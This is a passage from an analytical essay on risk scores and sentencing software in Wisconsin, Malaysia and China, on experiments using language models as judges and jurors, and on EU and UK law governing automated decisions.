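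If age and previous convictions predict as well as COMPAS, a state does not need a secret formula. It could publish one that fits on a single line, after testing it on its own population. A defendant and his lawyer could check both facts and redo the arithmetic in a few minutes, even on the morning of the hearing. They could then use the rest of their time to argue about whether he differs from other people with the same age and record.

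### After *Loomis*

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still using COMPAS from intake onwards, according to its report for the 2025 fiscal year. In a student thesis based on the department's data, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that the scores were broadly valid predictors but that sentence lengths might not follow them. She interpreted this as a sign that judges depart from the scores. Under *Loomis*, however, judges may not use the scores to set the severity of a sentence, so a weak connection should be expected. Randomised trials are a better way to learn how judges use such scores.

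A 2019 Idaho law dealt with secrecy more directly. It opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection, gives defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to resist disclosure in a criminal case. It applies to release before trial, not to sentencing.

Michigan planned to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the non-profit Recidiviz to help sort prisoners into five security levels. A staff committee appointed by the warden used to decide these levels. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026) that officials expected predictions of violence to improve by about 30%, but that they would not disclose the data behind the estimate.

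The same article cites a ProPublica investigation in Louisiana, where a risk score can automatically rule out parole. A program there rated a blind 70-year-old man who used a wheelchair as a moderate risk despite his clean disciplinary record, and that rating disqualified him from parole. The Wisconsin court had assured Loomis that he could always ask the judge to give other facts more weight than the score, but the man in Louisiana could not make that argument to a parole board.

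## Sentence recommendation software in Malaysia and China

Magistrates in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak use software that recommends a specific punishment, such as ten months in prison. Its purpose is to advise on how severe a sentence should be. Wisconsin's highest court told judges not to use a risk score to decide that. In China, prosecutors may use similar software to propose a sentence. A suspect who admits guilt then signs to accept the proposal, usually before a judge has seen the case.

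### How the Malaysian tool works

The courts developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government. At first it covered only drug possession and rape, and it drew on cases registered in the two states' courts between 2014 and 2019. Sabah began using it in February 2020 and Sarawak followed on 21 April, according to DayakDaily's *AI aids Sarawak court in sentencing of 205 drugs, criminal cases*.

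A magistrate enters facts about the offence and the offender, and the recommendation appears within minutes. The Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak told Liew, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, that reading the earlier cases lawyers submit takes at least an hour. Simon Siah, a Sarawak lawyer quoted in The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022), said the screen shows what percentage of past cases led to prison or a fine, and the length of the prison terms or the size of the fines.

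Published accounts differ on the inputs. Disruptive Tech Asia mentions the age of the accused and the type and weight of the drug. The Chief Judge listed employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) adds the criminal record, at least for the version used elsewhere in Malaysia. An acquittal should not lengthen a sentence for another offence, so the Chief Judge may have meant convictions, but a defence lawyer would need to know which.

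According to Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, the developer removed race from the calculation. Race could still affect the result indirectly, because nationality stayed in and jobs may differ between ethnic groups. None of the published lists includes motive. Foong Cheng Leong of the Bar Council, which represents lawyers, told The Star that the software might not distinguish someone who steals milk powder for a starving child from someone who steals a phone to sell.

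In January 2020 David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, promised that the courts would disclose the algorithm (The Sun, *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*, 2020). Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) still had to guess at its components from what one judgment disclosed. They discussed two standard methods, linear regression, which would add up weighted factors to reach a number of months, and logistic regression, which would estimate the probability of an outcome, such as prison instead of a fine. A defendant would need the weights to check the result of either method.

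### The first contested case

On 19 February 2020 Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, appeared before a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu. He had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The software recommended ten months in prison, and a former federal judge quoted in Bernama's *AI Must Remain As An Assistive Tool, Not Decision Maker* (2025) said that it gave this sentence a probability of 54%. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, imposed 12 months. (Chandran's article has her following the recommendation, but reports from the hearing contradict this.)

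Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) describes the objection that Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, made first. He argued that a court should consider only the material presented to it, and that using the software breached the constitutional guarantees of personal liberty and equality before the law. He accepted that Kakayun could ignore the recommendation but feared that it would influence her anyway. According to New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), she replied that the tool would use data based on both sides' arguments to help her decide.

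Ismail had asked for less than five months, to run alongside an eight-month sentence for drug use that Modili had been serving since 16 December. Assuming the new sentence ran from the day of the hearing and there was no early release, five months would have added nothing to Modili's time in prison, ten months would have added about four months, and the 12 months he received added about six.

Kakayun also sentenced another of Ismail's clients that day, a 26-year-old man with 0.16 grams of the same drug. The software recommended nine months and she followed it. Modili, who was 43, had one-sixteenth as much but got a longer recommendation. His other drug case might explain this, but so might his age or his job, and the recommendation alone did not show which factor had made the difference. This matters because a court can justify a longer sentence for a repeat offender much more easily than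 one based on age.

The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence without explaining why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The appeal helped him but gave other defendants no ruling they could use on the constitutional objection.

Wong thought the tool helped defendants because they could hear the likely sentence before deciding whether to maintain a guilty plea. That is a real benefit, since they would otherwise have only a rough idea of the sentence. Bernama reported that courts would tell both sides the tool's result before sentencing. But Siah said magistrates consult the tool after mitigation, when the defence has already argued for a lighter sentence. In 2022 lawyers could not run the tool themselves, so they had only the rest of the hearing to respond. Foong proposed amending the Criminal Procedure Code to let lawyers see the recommendation before coming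 to court.

### How often magistrates departed from it

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed cases from the two states and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Chandran reports that some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, while others gave higher ones because they thought the suggested sentence would not deter people. The institute thought that five years of data was somewhat limited and that removing race did not make the system perfect. The evidence mostly concerns drug cases. When DayakDaily reported on a demonstration in Kuching, Sarawak's courts had received 203 recommendations for drug possession and two for rape.

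Magistrates departed from the recommendation in two-thirds of cases, which is good evidence that they were not simply copying it, but doesn't show that they ignored it. A magistrate who would have chosen five months, sees a recommendation of ten and settles on eight has departed from it, yet the software has added three months to the sentence. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare similar cases decided with and without the software. Ismail told Chandran that the software "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its answer without question. Roger Chin, a lawyer in Sabah, saw nothing wrong with junior judges relying on it and considered it better than gut feeling or personal bias.

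Courts in Kuala Lumpur began testing the software in mid-2021 on about 20 types of offence. The Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines and had no chance to gather lawyers' views. The recommendations were based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, so magistrates in the capital saw what courts in other states had done. In one assault case, the software recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. The test reportedly ended in April 2022.

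In December 2025 the Chief Justice of Malaysia, Wan Ahmad Farid, said that judges in Sabah and Sarawak were still using the tool but were not bound by it, and that the judiciary was exploring its use on the Peninsula (Malay Mail (2025)). That year the High Court in Sandakan rejected a complaint that a recommended ten-month sentence for 0.07 grams was excessive, finding that the magistrate had weighed everything relevant. As in Wisconsin, the court decided the appeal on the human judge's reasons and did not examine the software.

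By July 2026 Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no compulsory training for judges in using it. According to Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026), Wan Ahmad Farid told a law conference that a practice direction for lawyers and court officers was weeks away, and that judges already had guidelines. He was worried about AI-written submissions that are persuasive but wrong, which is a different problem from software that recommends sentences. Malaysia has never signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so that treaty's right to adequate time for a defence does not bind it.

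### Software in Chinese criminal cases

Shanghai's "206" system is named after 6 February 2017, the date the central authorities gave the project to the city's High People's Court. The court built it with the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and police, prosecutors and judges share it. The software compares the case file with a list of the evidence that the offence requires and flags gaps and contradictions, such as an unsigned interview record. It can also find similar cases and provide a reference point for the sentence. In January 2019 a Shanghai court used it at a public hearing to display evidence on screen as people spoke.

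Checking evidence in this way could protect an innocent suspect if a prosecutor sees a gap in the evidence and drops the case. It could also help the police repair a weak file before the defence sees it. The effect depends partly on whether the defence learns what the software flagged.

Other Chinese tools flag unusual sentences. Courts in Jiangsu province have used software that compares a judge's draft with similar past cases and warns the judge if the proposed sentence is too far from them. Court managers may also see the warning. The judge can still depart from the usual range but has to be ready to defend the decision to a superior, which may discourage leniency as much as harshness. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) contrast China's far-reaching adoption of such systems with American courts' more cautious and fragmented approach.

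In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts. Under the opinion, AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results are for reference only, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time. The opinion also encourages courts to use deviation warnings. It requires that responsible bodies be able to test the systems, but sets out no procedure for a defendant to obtain the output in his own case.

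Development has continued under that policy, and the Supreme People's Court released its own legal language model in November 2024. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes Chinese software that reviews files, drafts decisions in simple cases and detects procedural errors by judges.

### The fast-track procedure

China's legislature added a fast-track procedure to the Criminal Procedure Law in 2018, after several years of pilots. A single judge can use it if the likely sentence is three years or less, the facts are clear and the evidence is sufficient. The defendant must also admit guilt, accept the punishment and agree to the procedure. It excludes minors, people who are blind, deaf or mute, and people with a mental illness that limits their capacity. It also excludes cases in which a co-defendant disputes the charge or the proposed sentence.

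Prosecutors have ten days to decide whether to charge, and the court then has ten days to finish the case. Each limit rises to 15 days if the sentence may exceed one year. The process after the police investigation can therefore take 20 to 30 days, much longer than French immediate trial. But the hearing generally omits the examination of evidence and the argument between the two sides. The judge must still check that the admission is voluntary, listen to any defence lawyer and let the defendant make a final statement. Chinese press accounts often describe hearings of under ten minutes.

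Most of the bargaining happens earlier, in the prosecutor's office or the detention centre. The suspect signs a statement accepting the charge, the proposed sentence and the procedure, normally with a lawyer present. A suspect without his own lawyer is helped by a duty lawyer, who can advise him, comment to the prosecutor and, once the case reaches the prosecutors, read the file. The duty lawyer does not ordinarily represent him at the hearing. Chinese scholars have complained that many duty lawyers do little more than witness the signature.

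Prosecutors in China can use the software before the defendant signs a plea agreement. Guidance that the country's top prosecution office issued in 2021 allows them to analyse a case and calculate a sentence with a program, then adjust the result to the circumstances. How often they do so is not public.

Suppose the program suggests a ten-month sentence and the prosecutor proposes it. The suspect has to decide whether to sign. He may not know that software produced the figure, and his lawyer has little time to work out an alternative. Once he signs, the court should generally adopt the proposal under the law, unless, for example, the conduct was not a crime, the admission was involuntary or the sentence is clearly inappropriate. Prosecutors have reported that courts adopt well over 90% of their proposals. At the hearing, the judge has a signed agreement and little reason to ask where the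 figure came from.

The defendant can still object, and if he denies the facts, the judge must change the procedure. But by then he has more to lose, because official sentencing guidelines allow a reduction of up to 30% for admitting guilt and accepting punishment. A man facing ten months might risk 14. He can also appeal within ten days. An appeal court cannot increase the sentence if only the defendant appeals, but it can if the prosecutors also challenge the judgment. Prosecutors have done this when defendants accepted a reduced sentence and then appealed.

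The arrangement may benefit a guilty person, who gets a shorter sentence and spends less time in custody waiting for it. But an innocent person, or a guilty one whose sentence was badly calculated, has the same reasons to sign.

### "AI judges" and the 97% prosecutor

Press reports have made Chinese courts sound more automated than official documents show them to be. Chandran's article, for example, mentions "AI judges in Chinese courts". The "AI judge" that the Beijing Internet Court introduced in 2019 was an animated figure that answered questions about procedure. The 2022 opinion does not allow a machine to decide cases, but it is not evidence of how closely each judge reads a draft.

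In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers had built an "AI prosecutor" that could bring charges with more than 97% accuracy. They had trained it on over 17,000 Shanghai cases from 2015 to 2020 and tested it with prosecutors in the city's Pudong district. It read a description of a case and chose among eight common offences, including theft, fraud and dangerous driving.

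The 97% therefore appears to measure how often the program chose the same charge as human prosecutors. It is a poor measure of whether the accused was guilty. Chinese courts convict more than 99.9% of defendants, so a program that predicted "guilty" every time would be over 99.9% accurate without ever identifying an innocent person. The figure also does not apply to sentencing, which is harder to predict. Ashraf (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, gives typical accuracy of 85–90% for predicting charges and 70–80% for more complex tasks such as sentencing. A sentencing prediction is counted as correct if it matches the past sentence, whether or not that sentence was right.

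### Whether consistency makes sentences fairer

Officials in both countries defend these tools mainly as a way to make sentencing more consistent. Wong said that people everywhere complain when one court imposes a year in prison and another only a fine. The complaint is serious because a defendant's punishment should not depend on which magistrate is sitting that day. Software can reduce this variation. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared language models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases and found that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did.

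Reducing variation between sentences can be an improvement even if the software is biased. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is six months, and three judges would give four, eight and 12 months. Their average squared error is (4 + 4 + 36)/3, or about 14.7. Software trained on their decisions might always recommend the average, eight months, which has a squared error of 4. The software does much better by this measure, but it is wrong every time, and a defendant who would have received four months now receives eight.

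The uniform mistake is also harder to challenge. When sentences vary, a defendant sentenced to 12 months can point to someone who got four. If everybody gets eight, he has no such comparison, so he must argue that the usual sentence is wrong, which a magistrates' court is unlikely to accept. Sentences that follow the software may then become data for its next version and make eight months look better established.

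The calculation also assumes that the cases are alike. A program can compare only the details somebody has entered, so it may not distinguish between the two thieves in Foong's example. Treating them identically would be unfair, even though it would be consistent with the data. Adding more inputs would help, but each new category leaves fewer past cases to compare.

In a book on AI and sentencing, the philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare software with existing courts rather than with an unrealized ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, replies that we cannot call a change an improvement without knowing what ideal we are aiming for. Chiao is right that imperfect software might do better than imperfect judges. But the reply seems stronger to me here, because measuring variation in sentences does not show whether eight months is too long.

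Malaysia's experience does not show whether its tool reduced variation in sentences. Magistrates followed it in only a third of the cases studied, and there seems to be no published comparison of how widely sentences varied before and after 2020. Making the recommendations binding would make sentences more uniform but would remove the discretion that officials cite as the main safeguard.

Published guidelines can provide some of the same consistency without secret weights. China's sentencing guidelines set ranges for a starting point, add time for the facts of the offence to reach a benchmark, and adjust that benchmark by stated percentages. A defendant with a benchmark of 20 months and a 30% reduction can check that the sentence should be 14 months, and his lawyer can argue that the benchmark should have been lower. They can do this even in a short meeting if the prosecutor shows them the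 calculation before asking for a signature.

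## Experiments with language models as judges and jurors

The Malaysian and Chinese tools recommend a sentence for someone whose guilt is usually no longer in dispute. Researchers have also asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide whole cases. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can read testimony and legal argument in ordinary English and return a verdict with reasons. No court is known to have left a criminal verdict to a language model. The evidence comes from mock trials, old appeals and invented cases, and much of it concerns models that their developers have since replaced.

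### Three chatbots on a jury

On 24 October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and the models received their words as text during the trial. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who presided, based the facts on a juvenile case in which he had represented the accused.

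The fictional defendant was Henry Justus, a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. A white 15-year-old testified that another boy had demanded money while Justus stood behind him and stared menacingly. The prosecution argued that Justus had helped the robbery through his size and position. Justus testified that he had not moved towards the victim and knew nothing about a robbery, so the verdict depended on what he had intended.

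UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial of a teenager, Justus, with three language models as jurors. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards guilty because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently, Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty, on the grounds that Justus's presence and an ambiguous reaction did not prove a shared intent. In the real case, the judge convicted quickly and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

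One trial can't establish that the models corrected a human mistake. The models read a transcript of students acting out a similar case, while the judge had watched the actual witnesses. Nobody knows for certain what the real boy intended, so there is no way to check either verdict.

Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models had given confidence scores of about 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. If 0.55 was the probability of guilt, the law would require an acquittal, because that is far too low for a conviction and well below even the 92% threshold in *Mercy*. Either the models had not applied the standard of proof or the number was not a probability, and a defendant would want to know which.

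### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. They repeated other researchers' experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Everything else stayed the same, so the researchers could see which of the two factors affected the outcome.

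Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had done the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant.

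In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a follow-up experiment on deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. The experiment counted any departure from the rule as an error, so it favours a decision-maker that never departs from rules.

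Posner thinks this strictness may be a weakness, since law students are strict in the same way and few people would want them as judges. For a criminal defendant, whether it is a weakness probably depends on the stage of the case. A judge deciding guilt is supposed to ignore whether the accused is likeable. At sentencing, a judge this strict might also ignore illness or remorse, which the law often allows judges to consider.

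Both experiments also gave the model the facts of the case. The sub-postmasters and the people wrongly listed as ByLock users disputed the facts, and a model's skill at applying precedent would not have helped it establish whether the money was missing.

### The same case, run again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found an element of chance in language models' answers. As a parallel, they mention that in 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who had settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. They used a language model to condense 500 federal appeals, all decided by a two-to-one vote, into five paragraphs each, with the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then gave each summary, unchanged, to three other models 20 times each, at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should make the output as predictable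 as possible.

Claude 3.5 gave different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These were leading models in early 2025 but are now out of date. The cause is uncertain, but tiny differences in how separate computers round and add numbers may change a close result. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

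The questions were difficult by design, so ordinary cases should produce steadier answers. Tests outside law suggest that the problem persisted in newer models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers, and its verdict varied across ten identical runs on 10 of 50 items. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a similar task without changes and found that 21.2% of outcomes changed, although it had deliberately chosen two closely matched chatbots. A case with overwhelming evidence would probably get the same verdict every time, so the instability would mostly affect people whose guilt is in real doubt.

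Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results also bear on the UNC jury. The three models they tested agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time, but agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time. The summaries may have favoured one side on some questions, or similar training may have given the models the same leanings. If training is the reason, a unanimous vote by three chatbots is weaker evidence than a unanimous vote by three people who think independently, even before the chatbots start to exchange views.

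### Advocates, speeches and irrelevant details

A court should respond to good arguments without simply rewarding the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this with 15 split appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Arguments by two different advocates then went to 20 judge set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so one that won much more than half the time was winning through its advocacy rather than a better case.

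The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge model. Large commercial models were generally less easily swayed than the others. A model that cannot distinguish strong arguments from weak ones would also produce a figure close to 50%, so a low figure is not always a good sign. The experiment had no human judges for comparison, and human judges also respond to skilful lawyers. Even so, these figures give a defendant with a poor lawyer reason to worry about a machine judge.

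A defendant's own statement may not help either. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) created 500 criminal cases designed to be arguable and had 20 models play jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. Each juror decided with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. With the statement, 15 of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average.

| Model | Milder verdict after the statement | Harsher verdict | No change |
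|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in any of these studies. Some of the changes may be random variation between runs, but that would not explain why one model became milder and another harsher. A lawyer advising a defendant on whether to speak would therefore need to know which model was on the jury. The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds matched their own. That finding is harder to apply to a real AI juror, because Wu told the models to imitate particular kinds of people.

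Models can also react to details that should not matter. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. They asked 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized, to choose sentences. Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments on average. Some of these changes could be due to chance, so they also tested whether particular details consistently pushed sentences up or down. In 14 of the 15 models they ran at zero temperature, they found more such effects than chance would explain.

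Where the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. They tended to give longer ones to people with rural household registration. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. The models that predicted real sentences most accurately were also the most biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits as well as their rules. Bias can also favour a minority. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* found that six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones. Changing the instructions reduced the gap but did not remove it.

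### Why matching past verdicts does not measure guilt

Most studies of verdict prediction, like the test of the Shanghai "AI prosecutor", count an answer as correct if it matches the official decision. By that measure, a program that predicted Seema Misra's conviction would have been correct until the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and incorrect afterwards, although what she had done in her post office had not changed.

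Another problem is that these programs usually learn from descriptions of the facts in written judgments, which tend to follow the prosecution's account, as Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean acquittals. The best earlier method, trained partly on artificial examples of innocence, labelled 82.93% of these defendants guilty.

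Their remedy is to add a defence lawyer. One copy of a model acts as the judge and decides whether the conduct fits the offence. Another copy argues for the defence, and the judge model then reconsiders. The process repeats for justifications such as self-defence, and again for grounds such as insanity, but stops as soon as one stage leads to acquittal. This method reduced the false positive rate on the Korean cases to 16.69%. That rate is the share of acquitted people whom the program classified as guilty, and some of them may in fact have been guilty. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

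The improvement had a cost, which appeared in a separate test on Chinese cases that included guilty defendants. Adding the lawyer reduced the false positive rate from 53.21% to 10.71%, but the share of guilty people whom the program acquitted rose from 3.93% to 33.93%. Applied to an invented group of 900 guilty and 100 innocent defendants, the rates give these results:

| | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
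|---|---|---|---|
| Always "guilty" | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Without the lawyer | 53 | 35 | 91% |
| With the lawyer | 11 | 305 | 68% |

The program with a defence lawyer convicts the fewest innocent people but has by far the lowest overall accuracy of the three. A developer who advertised only the last column would lead a court to buy one of the other two. Before anyone chooses a program, legislatures and courts should decide whether 42 fewer wrongful convictions justify 270 more wrongful acquittals, which is a question about values.

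Correlation has a similar weakness as a measure of sentencing accuracy, because a model that added five years to every real sentence would have a perfect correlation. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, reported a strong correlation between models' sentences and real ones. Hu and colleagues found that their models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, usually because they were too harsh.

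*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a study of 123 retired judges, used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark and acknowledged that nobody knows the correct one. The models came closer to that average than the judges did. An average is a defensible guide to sentence length but not to guilt, because the accused either committed the crime or did not, whatever most judges think.

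### What a challenge to a model's verdict would involve

If a court used a language model, a defendant who wanted to show that its verdict was wrong would first need access to the same model. Companies that run models over the internet update and withdraw them, and an appeal can take years. Using a different model could reverse the result. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on contract disputes in which GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. A court would therefore have to require the supplier to keep the exact version available until every appeal was over.

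The defence would also need everything that went into the model, including the instructions, the settings, the evidence in its original order and any summary that another program had prepared. If the summary left out an alibi, the verdict could be wrong even if the model's reasoning contained no errors.

With both of these, the defence could run the case again. One rerun would not be enough. If a model convicts in 90% of runs, the chance of ten convictions in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The defence would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one acquittal. The court would also have to decide in advance how many runs to allow and how to treat a split result. Otherwise each side could keep rerunning the case until it got the answer it wanted. Following the majority would make the verdict more stable, but a split of 20 to nine might be a reason to doubt guilt.

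Reading the model's reasons would not replace these tests, because the reasons are also generated text and need not describe what caused the verdict. In his lecture, Posner gave this as one of the main obstacles to replacing judges. Suttle and Lillis occasionally saw a judge model give reasons favouring one party and then name the other as the winner. Wu checked for such contradictions and had the model decide again whenever there was one. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real court it would amount to discarding a verdict.

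Changing one fact and rerunning the case is a better way to find the cause of a verdict than reading the model's written reasons. Suppose a model convicts a defendant in 14 of 20 runs when the papers describe him as a rural resident, and in eight of 20 when they describe him as a city resident. That gap could be chance. If the figures were 70 and 40 out of 100, chance would be a very poor explanation, even if the written reasons never mentioned where he lived.

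Nobody can do this with a human judge, who may also be unaware of what influenced her. In this respect a model could be easier to challenge than a person, and several hundred runs might take only hours. But the defence would need access to the model and its inputs.

### A right to a human judge

Some people object to machine judges in principle, and better testing would not satisfy them. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that the right to a fair trial requires access to a human judge. Chakravarti makes a related argument for human jurors, who can imagine being in the defendant's position and know that they may be about to hurt an innocent person. Unlike a language model, they will have to live with their decision. Requiring a unanimous verdict lets 12 people share the moral burden, and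 by convicting they accept responsibility for the punishment.

Eisha Jain, a law professor on the UNC panel, added a political argument. An American jury can acquit someone despite evidence of guilt if it thinks the case should never have come to court. This power limits the government's ability to enforce unpopular laws, and Jain doubted that the AI jurors would have considered using it. Juries have also used the power to acquit people who had attacked members of minorities, so it does not always serve justice. Posner gave a more modest reason, saying that in a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ...".

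The strongest reply to objections against AI judges and jurors is to compare them with existing courts. Human judges make mistakes, impose very different sentences for similar crimes and keep people waiting, sometimes in custody. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' decisions depended partly on how likeable the defendant seemed. Kennedy pointed out that most American defendants never have a jury trial because they accept a plea bargain, so for them the alternative to an AI trial may be no trial. He still thinks AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them.

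The reply is persuasive about the state of the courts, but it does not yet justify replacing judges. Nobody has measured how often a leading model convicts innocent people in real contested cases, and this would be hard to measure because researchers rarely know for certain who is innocent. A model could also make the same mistake in every similar case, as with sentencing software, and an appeal court that used the same model might repeat the bias.

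A right to a human judge also needs to guarantee more than a person's signature on the decision, which defendants in the English single justice procedure already get. They might gain more from a program that flagged a missing document or an odd address, if a person then had the time and power to act on it.

### What courts allow

In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges in England, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The assistants would summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases that are ready for trial. The ministry said AI would play no part in judicial decisions. This may be hard to ensure, because anything the program leaves out of a summary could affect the decision of a judge who relies on it. The defence could check for omissions only if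 it saw the summary too.

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India adopted a policy that forbids district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. The policy also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person checked the result. These records could let a defendant find out that a court had used AI in their case.

American practice is less uniform. Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges reported using AI in some way. One appellate judge openly consulted a chatbot about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case.

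A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge, alleging that she had handed her entire decision to AI. He argued that a ruling made without human judgement was not a judicial act, so judges' usual immunity should not protect her. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected the argument because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial function. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (2026), Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it.

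A ruling can be appealed even though the judge is immune from lawsuits. But someone who suspects that software wrote the ruling has to persuade the appeal court that the ruling is wrong, and may have no record of what the judge entered into the software or what it produced.

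## European and British law on human involvement in automated decisions

Three sets of EU rules overlap, so a European who suspects that software made a decision about him first has to work out which law applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most companies and public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they use personal data to investigate, prosecute or punish crime. The AI Act adds duties for the suppliers and users of software that the EU classes as high-risk. Britain kept the first two in its own law when it left the EU and relaxed them in February 2026, but it never adopted the AI Act.

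| Decision | EU rule | British rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's software refuses a loan | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D |
| Police or prosecutors act on a program's result | National laws under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, and the AI Act if the program is high-risk | Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A–50D |
| A criminal court uses AI to help establish facts or apply the law | The same | The same |

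Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

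Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law allows the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. But it otherwise gives a suspect less protection than a bank customer has under the GDPR, because the rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision appear only in the directive's introductory recitals, which are not binding by themselves.

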